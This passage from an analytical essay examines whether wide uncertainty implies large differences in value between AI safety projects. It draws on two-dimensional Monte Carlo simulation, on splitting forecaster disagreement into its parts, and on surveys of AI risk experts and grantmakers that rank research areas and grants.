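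Errors alone can't explain why the estimates spread over ten orders of magnitude. If the uncertainty is a 90% range of two orders of magnitude, and errors are independent, then 236 chemicals with the same true dose would produce estimates spread over only about three and a half. Most of the uncertainty came from the properties of the particular chemical, especially its half-life, so it would not have cancelled in a comparison. Even so, the size of the uncertainty gave no indication of how much the chemicals differed. Hertwich and colleagues could see the differences because they had an estimate for each chemical, based on its own data, with uncertainty much smaller than the gaps between chemicals.

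The inference from wide beliefs to wide differences between projects is strongest when the projects' unknowns are independent. Suppose a funder's 90% range for the value of each of many projects spans a factor of 1,950, and the funder is well calibrated, meaning that 90% of these ranges contain the true value. The true values are then like independent draws from the funder's wide distributions, so their spread will match the width of the beliefs. In a large portfolio, the top 1% of projects would account for about half the total value, and two random projects would typically differ by a factor of nine.

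The inference is valid in this case, but it doesn't help the funder choose between projects. If the funder has the same belief about every project, every project has the same expected value, about 14 times the median. Until someone learns more, choosing at random is as good as any other choice.

Real funders usually see some difference between projects. Suppose their best estimates have a standard deviation of 0.3 across projects, and the independent uncertainty about each project has a standard deviation of 1.0. These numbers are from the earlier example, but the larger one is now specific to each project. Once the results are known, two projects typically differ in value by a factor of ten. Today, a funder can act only on the projects' expected values, which typically differ by a factor of 1.9.

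Wide independent uncertainty can still justify research before funding. If a funder held the same wide belief about each of ten projects, and could learn their true values before backing the best one, the expected value would be about 7.6 times that of a random pick. This fits Kaufman's conclusion that effective altruists are right to prioritise evaluation and measurement. However, the gain depends on learning the projects' values before spending the money. An interview or a small pilot may show whether a team is competent, but not whether a rival lab will publish the same result first.

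### What the best case needs

A wide belief about one project implies a wide spread across projects only if the unknowns are mostly independent across projects. In the next table, the width of the belief about each project stays fixed at a factor of 1,950, and only the correlation between the logarithms of the projects' unknown values changes.

| Correlation between projects | Typical ratio between two projects |
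|---|---|
| 0 | 9.0 |
| 0.5 | 4.7 |
| 0.9 | 2.0 |
| 0.99 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 1 |

A person could give the same range for every project in every row of this table. Each range describes one project, but the spread across projects depends on how their values are correlated. Anyone who infers a wide spread from wide beliefs therefore has to explain which unknowns make the beliefs wide and why those unknowns would turn out differently for different projects.

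The ranges also have to be the right width. A careful forecaster who has been badly wrong before may widen every range to be safe. If the specific uncertainty should have a standard deviation of 0.3 and the forecaster uses 1.0, the ranges imply that two projects typically differ by a factor of nine, when the real factor is 1.9. An overconfident forecaster's ranges would be too narrow and would hide large differences.

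A good track record does not establish that a forecaster's errors on different projects are independent. A forecaster might give 90% ranges for a hundred identical projects in each of many fields, and be perfectly calibrated because 90% of all the ranges contain the true value. But within any one field, either all hundred ranges would contain the true value or all hundred would miss it, because the projects share one true value. AI safety is one field, and many of its largest unknowns will be settled only once.

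Finally, the spread of the beliefs has to come from uncertainty about the projects. If a funder's range is wide because they can't decide how much future generations matter, learning more about the projects won't narrow it. When all the projects protect the future to the same extent, the answer to that moral question also multiplies every project's value by the same factor, so it belongs in C.

### Keeping the two apart in a simulation

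Many people build their estimates in Monte Carlo software, which draws random values for each factor and shows the spread of the results. William Briggs's *The Difference Between Variability & Uncertainty In Risk* quotes a warning from the EPA's website that such software treated uncertainty as if it were variability. An ordinary simulation of a set of projects does this if it draws new values for every factor each time and pools all the results.

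Two-dimensional Monte Carlo simulation uses two loops, one inside the other. The outer loop draws the things nobody knows that are common to all the projects. The inner loop then goes through the projects while those values stay fixed. For the model with standard deviations of 1.0 and 0.3, it looks like this:

```
repeat 1,000 times:                # outer loop: possible worlds
    draw C from Normal(0, 1.0)     # one draw for all projects
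    for each of 1,000 projects:    # inner loop: projects
        draw S from Normal(0, 0.3)
        value = 10^(C + S)
    record the median value
    record 95th percentile ÷ 5th percentile
```

Each pass through the outer loop produces one possible world, with its own set of project values. The median project value varies by a factor of about 1,950 across the middle 90% of worlds. The ratio between good and poor projects hardly changes, averaging about 10 and falling between 8.7 and 10.8 in nine worlds out of ten.

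Moving the line that draws C into the inner loop gives each project its own chance of an AI catastrophe. The ratio between the 95th and 5th percentiles then jumps to about 2,700 in a typical world, and the medians become almost constant. The program now greatly exaggerates the differences between projects and wrongly makes the value of the whole portfolio look nearly certain, even though the distribution for a single project looks the same as before.

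For a real portfolio, the inner loop would use a separate distribution for each project, centred on its best estimate. Projects in the same research agenda would share one draw for the unknowns common to that agenda. If the 0.3 is also unknown, the outer loop can draw it too. Under the EPA's guidance on Monte Carlo analysis, analysts should state whether each input distribution represents mostly variability, mostly uncertainty or a mixture, and check for correlations between inputs. Doing this for a list of AI safety factors would quickly show how much of the width is shared across projects.

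Simon (1999), in *Two-Dimensional Monte Carlo Simulation and Beyond*, applied the method to people who ate fish from Lake Hartwell, which a capacitor factory had polluted with PCBs. He simulated 1,000 anglers with different weights, eating habits and years of exposure, then drew 1,000 possible values of an uncertain quantity for each angler.

When the average concentration of PCBs in the fish was uncertain, an angler in the middle of the risk distribution had an extra lifetime cancer risk of 2.1 to 2.5 in 10,000. When the amount of fish people ate was uncertain, the range was 1.1 to 5.9 in 10,000. For anglers at the 95th percentile of risk, it was 18 to 33 in 10,000. Because Simon separated uncertainty about the risk from differences in risk between anglers, he could see that better data on eating habits would narrow the estimates far more than better data on the fish, but that no data would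 remove the large gap between the typical angler and the most exposed ones.

Simon put the people in the outer loop and the unknowns in the inner one, and drew the uncertain values separately for each angler. The order of the loops wouldn't matter if everyone got the same draw of a shared unknown. Separate draws suit unknowns that differ from person to person, such as which fish someone happens to catch, but not a mistake in the survey. Its estimates of how much fish people ate were based on the assumption that 40% of a fish's weight is edible, which Simon suspected was too high. If the true figure is 30%, every meal calculated that way was a quarter smaller than he thought, and those anglers' risks all fall together. Drawing that percentage separately for each angler would make the anglers look more different from one another than they are, and would understate the uncertainty about their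 average risk.

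## What does disagreement among experts reveal?

Disagreement among forecasters is an unreliable guide to uncertainty, although economists have long used it as a stand-in because it is easy to measure. They ask people for their best guesses of next year's inflation and see how far apart the guesses are. Expert disagreement is relevant to differences between AI safety projects only when experts disagree about which projects are better.

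### Splitting a pooled forecast

Some surveys ask each forecaster for a probability distribution instead of a single guess. In 1987 the economists Zarnowitz and Lambros used these distributions to separate forecasters' uncertainty from their disagreement. *Uncertain and Asymmetric Forecasts* (Vansteenberghe, 2024) traces the practice to them.

Suppose someone picks a forecaster at random, then draws a value at random from that person's distribution. Doing this many times produces the pooled distribution, whose variance splits exactly into two parts:

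variance of the pooled distribution = average of the individual variances + variance of the individual means

Subjective uncertainty is the average of the forecasters' individual variances, and forecaster disagreement is the variance of their means. In the invented table of raters and projects, the three raters valued project C at 1, 30 and 5, each with a range spanning a factor of 100. On a base-10 logarithmic scale, subjective uncertainty is 0.37 and disagreement is 0.36. They add up to a pooled variance of 0.73, all of which concerns the value of project C.

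The two parts can have very different sizes. In the European Central Bank's quarterly survey, about forty forecasters give a probability distribution for euro-area inflation a year ahead. Vansteenberghe (2026), in *Tolerable Inflation, Intolerable Uncertainty*, split the pooled variance for surveys from 1999 to 2026 and fitted lines to the results:

| Average forecast of inflation | Average individual variance | Disagreement | Disagreement's share of the total |
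|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (the bank's target) | 0.38 | 0.04 | 9% |
| 3% | 1.24 | 1.07 | 46% |

When forecasters expected inflation to be on target, nearly all gave the same central forecast, but each was still fairly unsure. Measuring only their disagreement would have missed about nine-tenths of the pooled variance. As expected inflation went from 2% to 3%, disagreement rose 28-fold, although individual variance only tripled. The figures for 2022 and 2023, when expected inflation was highest, are rough because many forecasters put much of their probability in the survey's open-ended top category.

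An average variance also hides differences between people. *A Closer Look at the Behavior of Uncertainty and Disagreement* (Rich and Tracy, 2018) found that some forecasters in the same survey were persistently much less certain than others.

The best figures for AI come from the Forecasting Research Institute, which regularly surveys a panel of AI experts and superforecasters, people with excellent forecasting records. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that individual experts' own uncertainty and disagreement between experts each made up roughly half of the total variation in their forecasts. Looking only at the experts' central forecasts would therefore miss about half of that variation.

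### What everyone misses together

Forecasters can agree and all be wrong. Once the outcome is known, their errors split in much the same way as the pooled variance:

average squared error = disagreement + squared error of the average forecast

If three people forecast inflation of 1.8%, 2% and 2.2%, and it turns out to be 5%, their disagreement accounts for only 0.3% of their average squared error. Something similar happened after the pandemic, when the average forecast in the European survey peaked at 5.1% while actual inflation peaked at 10.6%.

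Lahiri and Sheng's *Measuring Forecast Uncertainty by Disagreement* (2010) makes the corresponding point about uncertainty before the outcome is known: total uncertainty is disagreement plus the variability that forecasters expect from future shocks that will affect them all. A sudden rise in oil prices, for example, makes everyone's inflation forecast too low by about the same amount, so it doesn't show up in the gaps between forecasts. Disagreement is a better proxy for total uncertainty when conditions are stable and the forecasts are short-term. It is a poor proxy for uncertainty about AI in 2100, because that date is far away and conditions are not stable.

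The safety researcher Daniel Filan, one of 17 experts McLean (2024) interviewed for *Big Picture AI Safety*, described a possible shock of this kind. Not long before, many people had expected the first generally intelligent system to resemble AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program. Then language models became the most exciting work in AI. Researchers who shared the earlier expectation could have agreed closely about which safety work mattered and still all have had to revise their views at once.

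People may also agree because none of them knows much. In *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information*, Shrestha, Subedi and Shrestha (2026) imagine forecasters tracking a quantity that fluctuates around a long-run average. Each forecaster sees its true value only occasionally and makes the best forecast possible with the information they have.

Suppose one forecaster has just seen the true value of a quantity and another saw it three months ago. In a simulation by Shrestha and colleagues, 85% of any gap from the average persists to the next period. At that rate, if a period is a month, the expected squared difference between the two forecasts is 62% of the quantity's long-run variance. If both forecasters' information were a year older, this difference would be only about 1% of that variance. Each forecaster would then be almost as uncertain as someone who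 had never seen the quantity, and both would forecast close to the average.

This follows from a more general identity, in which the expected squared difference between the two forecasts equals the extra expected squared error of the forecaster with older information. Disagreement therefore reflects what one forecaster knows and the other doesn't, but not what neither knows.

The near-perfect agreement requires a quantity that tends to return to an average. AI progress may not behave that way, but evaluators who know nothing about a new organisation might well all assume that it is about as good as a typical one, and their agreement would be weak evidence of how good it is.

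Agreement can even increase as the world becomes less predictable. *Agreed and Disagreed Uncertainty* (Gambetti, Korobilis and colleagues, 2023) studied decades of answers from American consumers about whether business conditions were getting better or worse. Its index of disagreement tended to be low when common measures of economic uncertainty were high, partly because the index counts only the direction of each answer. In a recession, most people can agree that things are getting worse without knowing how much worse.

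Still, people often disagree more about things that are harder to predict. *When AI Advisors Agree* (2026) examines a council of AI models that forecast price changes. Their average error was about 10 percentage points in the quarter of cases where they disagreed least, and about 21 points where they disagreed most. A rule that always predicted no change had almost exactly the same error as the models in each group, so their agreement was not a sign of skill. The models had disagreed most about the prices that later moved most. Similarly, if grantmakers disagree more about one grant than another, that grant may simply be harder to judge.

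Disagreement sets a minimum on how wrong at least one expert must be. If one expert's estimate of a project's value is 100 times another's, at least one of them is wrong by a factor of 10 or more.

### Disagreement about level and about order

In the earlier example of disagreement alone, three raters valued every project at 1, 5 and 25 respectively. They disagreed only about level.

Suppose instead that one expert values agenda X at 100 and agenda Y at 1, while another values X at 1 and Y at 100. Both see a hundredfold difference between the agendas, but they disagree about which is more valuable.

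| Experts disagree about | Expert 1's values for X and Y | Expert 2's values for X and Y | Equal-weight averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level | 1 and 1 | 1,000 and 1,000 | 500.5 and 500.5 |
| Order | 100 and 1 | 1 and 100 | 50.5 and 50.5 |
| Both | 1,000 and 100 | 1 and 10 | 500.5 and 55 |

Ratios separate disagreement about level from disagreement about order. If dividing each expert's value for X by the same expert's value for Y gives the same ratio for everyone, the experts disagree only about level. In the earlier invented table, Rater 1 thinks project B is worth 20 times as much as project C, Rater 2 a thirtieth as much, and Rater 3 1.6 times as much, so they disagree about order.

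The two experts who rank X and Y in opposite orders both believe in a heavy tail. Whether their shared belief is good evidence of one depends on why they disagree about the ranking.

If exactly one of them is right, one agenda is worth 100 times as much as the other. A funder who thinks each expert is equally likely to be right should still value both agendas at 50.5 per million dollars and has no reason to prefer either. Finding out who is right would nearly double the value of the funder's money, to 100 per million. If each further million spent on an agenda does as much good as the last, a funder with $10 million should be willing to spend up to about $4.95 million to find out for certain.

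Both experts might instead be exaggerating. Perhaps each has noticed a real strength in one agenda and overrated it, and both agendas are worth 10. Then there is no difference to find, and any money spent looking for one is wasted. The equal-weight average of 50.5 is also five times too high. A geometric mean, which averages the logarithms, would give the correct value of 10 here, but would be five times too low if exactly one expert were right.

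The four numbers are the same in both cases, so the funder needs other evidence to tell the cases apart. The funder has some reason to suspect exaggeration when the experts work on the agendas they are rating. People tend to join the agenda they think is best, so researchers on two equally good agendas would often rank them in opposite orders.

### The chance of an AI catastrophe

Much of the best-known disagreement about AI risk is about how high the risk is. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts forecast threats to humanity. In the results, which Hadshar and the institute published in 2023, the median superforecaster gave a 2.13% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100, meaning one that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The median AI expert gave 12%. For human extinction caused by AI, the figures were 0.38%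 and 3%. However, both groups prioritized AI when asked where additional resources should go.

The gap was far larger in a smaller project by the Forecasting Research Institute, because the institute chose people who disagreed. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* reports that, among the 22 participants, the concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%. The first figure is 167 times the second, so whatever the right probability is, at least one group was wrong by a factor of about 13 or more.

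If each project removes a fixed share of this risk, the size of the risk multiplies every project's value by the same factor, so disagreement about it doesn't change how the projects rank. AI researchers surveyed by Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart also disagreed about the risk but broadly agreed that research on reducing AI risks should have higher priority. Depending on the wording of the question, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction.

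Past accuracy has not settled which level is right. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 38 questions from 2022 whose answers were known by mid-2025, on which superforecasters and experts did about equally well.

The institute asked its panel about catastrophe again in May and June 2026, this time under different assumptions about AI progress up to 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is merely a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the median expert's chance of an AI catastrophe, again defined as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years:

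| AI progress up to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

An expert who became convinced that AI progress would be rapid might consider catastrophe by 2100 five times as likely as before. That change would matter mainly to a funder choosing between AI safety and other causes.

The median expert attributed about 67% of all global catastrophic risk to AI if progress is rapid, but about 30% if it is slow. In the slow scenario, work on preventing pandemics or nuclear war would look better relative to AI safety work.

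Disagreement about the shared factor can also unintentionally skew a funder's ranking when the funder averages experts' estimates. In the last row of the table of agendas X and Y, the two experts favour different agendas by the same tenfold margin. Expert 1's numbers are much larger overall, so the equal-weight averages favour X by about nine to one. Averaging estimates from the institute's concerned and sceptical groups could have the same effect. If participants' estimates of value were proportional to their estimates of the risk, a concerned participant's ranking would count 167 times as much as a sceptic's.

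One argument for giving the concerned group's estimates more weight is that, if the group is right, there is much more risk to remove, so choosing the wrong project does more damage. But this argument works only if whoever is right about the size of the risk is also right about which projects reduce it. If those two judgements are unrelated, a funder should use the same risk figure in everyone's estimates before averaging them, and agendas X and Y would then have equal estimated value.

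### When the shared factor changes the order

Some shared factors don't cancel, such as the date of AGI in the earlier example of two projects that depend on it in opposite ways. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expected it by 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Together, these figures imply about a 20% chance by 2039 and a 60% chance between 2039 and 2100.

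Suppose one agenda makes current kinds of AI safer and is useful only if AGI arrives by 2039. Another develops theory that won't be ready until then, so it is useful only if AGI arrives later. If the two are otherwise equally good, the theoretical agenda is worth three times as much on these figures. Someone who gave AGI a 60% chance of arriving by 2039 and a 20% chance of arriving later would think the first agenda was worth three times as much. The two people disagree by a factor of nine about the agendas' relative value, even though they agree about how good each would be if AGI arrived at the right time for it.

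The panel's dates may be too late. In the same survey, the median expert expected that by the end of 2026, the best AI would complete software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours, with an 80% success rate. On 8 May, before the survey closed, the evaluation group METR reported a model that could already complete tasks that take a person 3 hours and 6 minutes.

The pace of progress also affects how agendas rank when they help in only one scenario. In the 2026 panel's median forecasts, the risk by 2100 is five times as high if progress is rapid as if it is slow. An agenda that helps only if progress is rapid is therefore more valuable than one that removes the same share of the risk only if progress is slow, as long as rapid progress is more than a fifth as likely as slow progress.

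Experts also disagree about whether an agenda addresses the real problem. Seven of the people McLean interviewed in 2023 and early 2024 thought the first human-level AI would be roughly a scaled-up language model with some changes, while four expected something quite different. An expert in the second group has more reason to doubt that studying the insides of today's language models will help later, even if they think a catastrophe is very likely.

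They also disagreed about what could go wrong. Seven at least partly accepted the story in which a misaligned AI takes over, and two explicitly rejected it. Some were more concerned about extreme inequality, instability or people gradually losing power as institutions decay. Better tools for detecting a deceptive AI might do a great deal to prevent a takeover but very little about these other problems.

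These interviews are a few years old, and McLean didn't choose a representative sample. The counts are minimums, since not everyone discussed every topic. The interviews still show that experts who all take AI risk seriously can have reasons to rank agendas differently.

Opposite predictions don't always lead to different rankings, though. Two of the seven who expected scaled-up language models argued for concentrating on these models regardless of how likely they were to lead to human-level AI, because researchers can study them now and can't study a system that doesn't exist. Someone who thought a different kind of AI was more likely could accept this argument and rank the same work first.

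Asking experts for forecasts that all assume the same scenario can help show where their disagreement comes from. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* reports that when economists and AI experts did this, most of their disagreement was about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less was about how quickly AI would advance. A similar study of AI safety could ask experts to assume the same date for AGI and the same chance of catastrophe, then estimate how much more valuable one project is than another. Any remaining disagreement would come from their views of the projects or from errors in their answers.

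## What have surveys of AI safety experts and grantmakers found?

Only a few surveys have asked people to compare the value of different AI safety work. Their results are like the raters' columns in the invented table, so they can show how much raters disagree and sometimes how unsure each rater is.

### Nine grants, valued twice

In his 2022 experiment, Sempere asked participants to compare the value of Open Philanthropy's grants using ratios, such as grant A being worth 2 to 8 times as much as grant B. They could do this without deciding how likely an AI catastrophe is, so most of their uncertainty about factors that affect both grants should have cancelled out.

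The six participants were friends or colleagues whose judgement Sempere trusted and who knew something about AI safety. The nine grants were all those above $10,000 that Open Philanthropy made in 2018 to reduce AI risk. They included $100,000 for the research group AI Impacts and $1.145 million for safety research at UC Berkeley. Participants estimated each grant's value in hindsight, counting only the difference the money made. A grant to a successful project could therefore be worth little if the project would have found funding elsewhere.

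Participants first valued the grants by two methods. In one, they used an app to estimate how many times as valuable one grant was as another, and the app combined their answers into a single set of values. In the other, they compared each grant with a reference grant in the same category, then compared the reference grants with one year of work by Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher. Together, the methods took 20 to 40 minutes, or about one or two minutes per estimate.

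Five participants used both methods on nine grants, which gave 45 pairs of 90% ranges. In 19 pairs, the two ranges did not overlap, so the same person had given incompatible answers about the same grant. One participant did this for six grants and another for only one.

When two ranges don't overlap, at least one of them misses the true value. At least 19 of the 90 ranges therefore missed, whereas only about nine of 90 well-calibrated 90% ranges would. This is direct evidence of estimation error, and it doesn't require knowing what any grant was really worth.

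Some of the 19 failures may come from the same mistake, though, because one bad comparison with a reference grant would shift every grant in that category. Some participants also gave ranges that included negative values, which Sempere's averaging method couldn't handle properly.

### Most of the value in one grant

After seeing both sets of results, participants gave a best guess for each grant. Many assigned most of the total value to a single grant and thought several others were close to worthless. One participant gave 71% of the value to a grant for research on the global politics of AI at Oxford, where GovAI was then based. That was 3.3 times as much as they gave their second-highest grant, a scholarship for two students.

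These figures are for whole grants, so they have to be divided by cost before they can be used as evidence about true dispersion as defined here. The Oxford grant was $429,770, at most 11% of the money. By this participant's estimates, it did at least 20 times as much good per dollar as the other eight grants put together. Another participant thought a fellowship programme was worth about 660 times as much as a grant for machine learning security at Stanford. The fellowship cost 11 times as much, so the ratio per dollar was about 58.

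We would expect large ratios like these if value were heavy-tailed, but they describe value in hindsight. By 2022 the participants could see what each grantee had done, including that Dafoe of GovAI had taken a senior job at DeepMind. Nine grants that looked equally promising in 2018 could have produced the same results through luck. Sempere was also unsure whether participants had estimated what the grants achieved or what someone should have expected from them beforehand. He thought their ranges were generally too narrow, since many spanned only one order of magnitude.

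### What an hour of discussion changed

About a month later, participants talked through the grants for an hour and then divided roughly 100 units of value among them. Sempere found that their new estimates mostly agreed. For the Oxford grant, the six ranges were:

| Participant | Range for the Oxford grant |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 to 1,000 |
| 2 | 48 to 90 |
| 3 | −16 to 54 |
| 4 | 41 to 124 |
| 5 | 23 to 233 |
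| 6 | 20 to 180 |

All six ranges overlap, but only between 48 and 54. Participant 1's range is so wide that it would overlap with almost anything. Participant 3 thought the grant might have done harm, while participant 2 was confident that it had done a lot of good. The change since the first round is also hard to measure, because Sempere reported means before the discussion and medians after it. The mean and median of a wide range can be far apart even if nobody has changed their mind.

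Participants' estimates may have converged because they learned from one another. If one person knows that a seminar series closed and another knows what the fellows went on to publish, sharing those facts should improve everyone's estimates. But Sempere had also sent them all a briefing that included some of his own opinions, which some participants complained about and others found useful. Participants may also have wanted to agree with people they respected. Participant 2 missed the discussion and only read the notes. Another participant, commenting on the results, attributed the convergence mostly to common sense and people moving points between grants.

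Sempere called convergence a weak but positive sign of accuracy, and suggested asking a separate group to value the grants independently. If the discussion only pulled everyone towards the group's average, the typical participant's error would shrink but the average would stay the same, so a funder already using the average would gain nothing.

*Valuing research works by eliciting comparisons from EA researchers* (Sempere, 2022) reports an earlier experiment in which six researchers compared pieces of research in a similar way, before any discussion. Participants' ranges, from the least to the most valuable work, ran from 5.1 to 12.6 orders of magnitude and averaged 7.6, or a factor of about 40 million. Sempere called the difference between participants "particularly worrying". The narrowest and widest ranges differ by 7.5 orders of magnitude, so at least one of those two participants must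 have been wrong about the range by a factor of 5,000 or more.

### Prices in alignment researchers

In 2024 the blogger Scott Alexander asked readers with experience of AI alignment, especially grantmaking, to put values on various goods. He received 61 responses and kept 50, discarding most of the others because they failed a question checking that respondents understood the instructions. He published the answers on the Effective Altruism Forum as *Results of an informal survey on AI grantmaking*.

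Respondents priced everything in units of one extra alignment researcher, meaning an average graduate of a training programme like MATS, which pairs new researchers with mentors. One of the goods was $1 million for a smart grantmaker who shared the respondent's values. The median answers made one researcher worth $125,000, so $1 million was worth eight researchers. Alexander warned that this median came from a wide range of estimates. The medians for some of the other goods were:

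| Good | Median value in researchers |
|---|---|
| A typical AI policy worker | 0.7 |
| A journalist covering AI | 1.2 |
| A maker of good explanatory videos | 2 |
| A technical AI academic | 5 |
| An extraordinary AI policy worker | 15 |
| A 5-point improvement in one big AI company's attitude to safety | 20 |
| A 5-point improvement in US AI policy | 65 |

The last value is 93 times the first, but this ratio doesn't measure a difference in value per unit of cost. Anyone would expect a change in US government policy to do more good than one policy worker, and the survey didn't ask what it would cost to get either. The comparison between an extraordinary policy worker and a typical one is more useful to a funder. That ratio is about 21, though the extraordinary worker may be much harder to find.

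One reader reported that $100,000, Alexander's rounded price for a researcher, was four to five times the cost of adding a place at MATS. Another objected that an extra graduate would probably be worse than the average one. People also spend dozens or hundreds of hours learning about the field before they apply, and somebody has to pay for some of that. Estimates of value per dollar therefore depend on which costs people count, as well as on how good they think the work is.

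The medians don't show whether respondents ranked the goods differently. If three people value one good at 1, 10 and 100 and another at 100, 10 and 1, respectively, both medians are 10, but only the second person values the goods equally.

### What respondents thought they were pricing

Several readers thought the questions were too vague for the numbers to mean much. The longest argument was about US policy. According to *Results of an informal survey on AI grantmaking*, a 5-point improvement moved the centre of the range of possible policies from the 50th percentile to the 55th, by the respondent's own definition of good outcomes.

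One reader found the median far too low, because it made this improvement worth only about as much as $8.1 million for a grantmaker, or 13 academics. He thought the respondents greatly overrated the alignment community compared with the US government. Alexander mostly agreed, but countered that the best AI think tanks were asking for $2 million to $5 million and seemed fairly influential, so perhaps $8 million could improve policy that much.

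Another reader said almost any clarification would change their answer enormously. After seeing the definition, they still thought they would choose 32.5 video makers over the policy improvement, because they expected policies at the 50th and 55th percentiles to be very similar. The two readers could agree about how much good policy matters and still give very different answers because they imagined different ranges of possible policies.

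The survey's descriptions of people were just as loose. One reader thought that researchers who fit its description of an exceptional researcher could vary in impact by four or more orders of magnitude. If so, the distribution of impact has an extremely heavy tail, but two respondents could also differ by a factor of 10,000 because they had different people in mind.

A reader who analysed the raw data, leaving out two questions Alexander had added partway through, nonetheless found that the answers formed three clusters: policy and think tanks, outreach, and technical work. Respondents who gave a high value to one kind of policy work tended to value other kinds highly too. In the earlier model of shared factors, this corresponds to disagreement about A, the part of a project's value that it shares with others in the same agenda. The reader was reassured that the answers meant something, but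 noted that they could still be wrong. People who consistently overrate policy work would produce the same clusters.

Alexander also found no interesting difference between people with policy experience and people with technical experience. This is weak evidence against the suspicion that everyone simply favours their own line of work.

### Agreement about 105 research areas

The broadest survey comes from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, divided technical research on AI reliability and security into 105 areas and invited 515 researchers to rate them. Only 53 did, about 10%. They chose the categories they knew best, and the average area received about five ratings. The published ranking covers the 76 areas that at least three people rated on both of these statements:

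- **Importance:** solving the area's core problems and putting the solutions into practice would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, meaning more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in economic damage.
- **Tractability:** an extra $10 million or so over two years would lead to significant, measurable progress.

Respondents rated each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Each area's "promise" score was the product of its two average ratings, with a maximum of 25. Research on predicting which new abilities will emerge as models grow scored highest, at 21.25, although only three people had rated its importance. The lowest score was 4.67, for a branch of theory about how neural networks learn.

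Experts agreed far more about some areas than others. This table gives the three areas with the lowest variance and the three with the highest:

| Research area | Variance of importance | Variance of tractability | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting hidden or unmeasured abilities | 0.38 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Security of systems with many AI agents | 0.29 | 0.40 | 0.34 |
| Checking and applying interpretability methods | 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.44 |
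| Datacentre security | 2.14 | 2.29 | 2.21 |
| Analysing features and circuits inside models | 2.95 | 2.17 | 2.56 |
| Building AI that people can formally verify | 2.63 | 2.97 | 2.80 |

If people picked their answers at random from 1 to 5, the variance would average 2. The 12 experts' ratings of verifiable AI varied more than that, so many must have been near opposite ends of the scale. With so few raters and so many areas, chance alone would make experts look unusually divided on a few areas.

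Ratings that average near the top of a scale have less room to vary. The seven experts who rated the importance of multi-agent security gave it an average of 4.57, so the variance could be at most about 1.8. The actual variance was 0.29, so the limit of the scale alone does not explain their agreement.

Two of the areas in the table belong to interpretability, and respondents who chose that category saw both, so mostly the same people probably rated them. They agreed that checking whether interpretability methods work is important, but were sharply divided about analysing features and circuits, the parts of a network that interpretability researchers try to identify. A funder who asked only about "interpretability" would have missed this difference between the two areas.

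### Why an agreement scale cannot show a heavy tail

The highest-scoring area in the survey scored only 4.6 times as much as the lowest-scoring one. This is not evidence that the areas have similar value, because the scale limits the possible ratio. The highest score on each question is five times the lowest, so no area's promise score could be more than 25 times another's.

The wording further limits what the answers show. An expert who thinks solving one problem would cut the risk by a tenth, and solving another would cut it by half, can strongly agree that each reduction would be significant. Agreement also depends on confidence. Someone may strongly agree that a reliable but modest line of work would help, and be neutral about one that has a small chance of removing most of the risk, even though the second could easily have the higher expected value.

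If five areas were worth 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000, and experts ranked them perfectly with scores from 1 to 5, the best area would get a third of the points but have 90% of the value. Experts could give the same scores to areas worth 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. A survey like this can show which areas experts prefer and how much their scores differ. But it provides almost no evidence of how much better the best area is, so it can't support or count against a heavy-tailed distribution of value.

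### A scale with the tail built in

A 2026 exercise by the security company Irregular and the research organisation RAND used the same 1-to-5 answers but stretched them afterwards. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, asked 14 experts at a workshop to rate the importance of 68 possible projects for protecting AI systems and defending against attacks that use AI. They then converted the scores:

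| Original score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Converted score | −10 | 0 | 1 | 10 | 100 |

The new numbers followed the descriptions in the participants' scoring guide, so a 5 was meant to be much better than a 4, but the participants didn't choose the factor of ten. Changing one person's answer from 4 to 5 raises the average of 14 people by 6.4 points. In the published table, the project rated most important, a US strategy to deter the theft or sabotage of AI, averaged 46.89, and the one rated least important, an online hub of security resources, averaged 8.75. Six people answering 5 instead of 4 would produce a gap that large.

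The conversion also changes how much the experts seem to disagree. In an example from Gekker and colleagues, seven experts rate a project 4 and three rate it 5. On the original scale, the standard deviation is 0.48 and the experts nearly agree. On the converted scale, it is 43.5, which is larger than the average of 37. Gekker and colleagues therefore reported disagreement on the original scale, where standard deviations ranged from 0.50 to 1.34.

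To estimate cost-effectiveness, they asked seven other experts how much effort each project would take, and counted the efforts already under way:

cost-effectiveness = average importance ÷ (average effort × (existing efforts + 1))

Adding one to the number of existing efforts gives each effort an equal share of the credit, so a new project joining nine others gets a tenth. The results in the published table range from 0.02 for confidential computing, which uses special hardware to protect models and data while they are in use, to 2.29 for the resource hub, a roughly 100-fold difference.

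Importance explains none of this factor, because the experts thought confidential computing was about five times as important as the hub. The denominators must therefore differ by a factor of roughly 500. The wide spread in cost-effectiveness reflects seven people's judgements of effort and a count of existing projects, which would miss confidential work. Any errors in those inputs also widen the spread.

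Irregular's *Introducing AI Security Priorities* (2026) says that many of the most important priorities are among the hardest to carry out. Only one of its 68 projects, developing ways to audit AI companies and systems, ranked in the top ten for both importance and cost-effectiveness. If the two rankings were unrelated, their top tens would share one or two projects on average, so the small overlap is not strong evidence of a trade-off.

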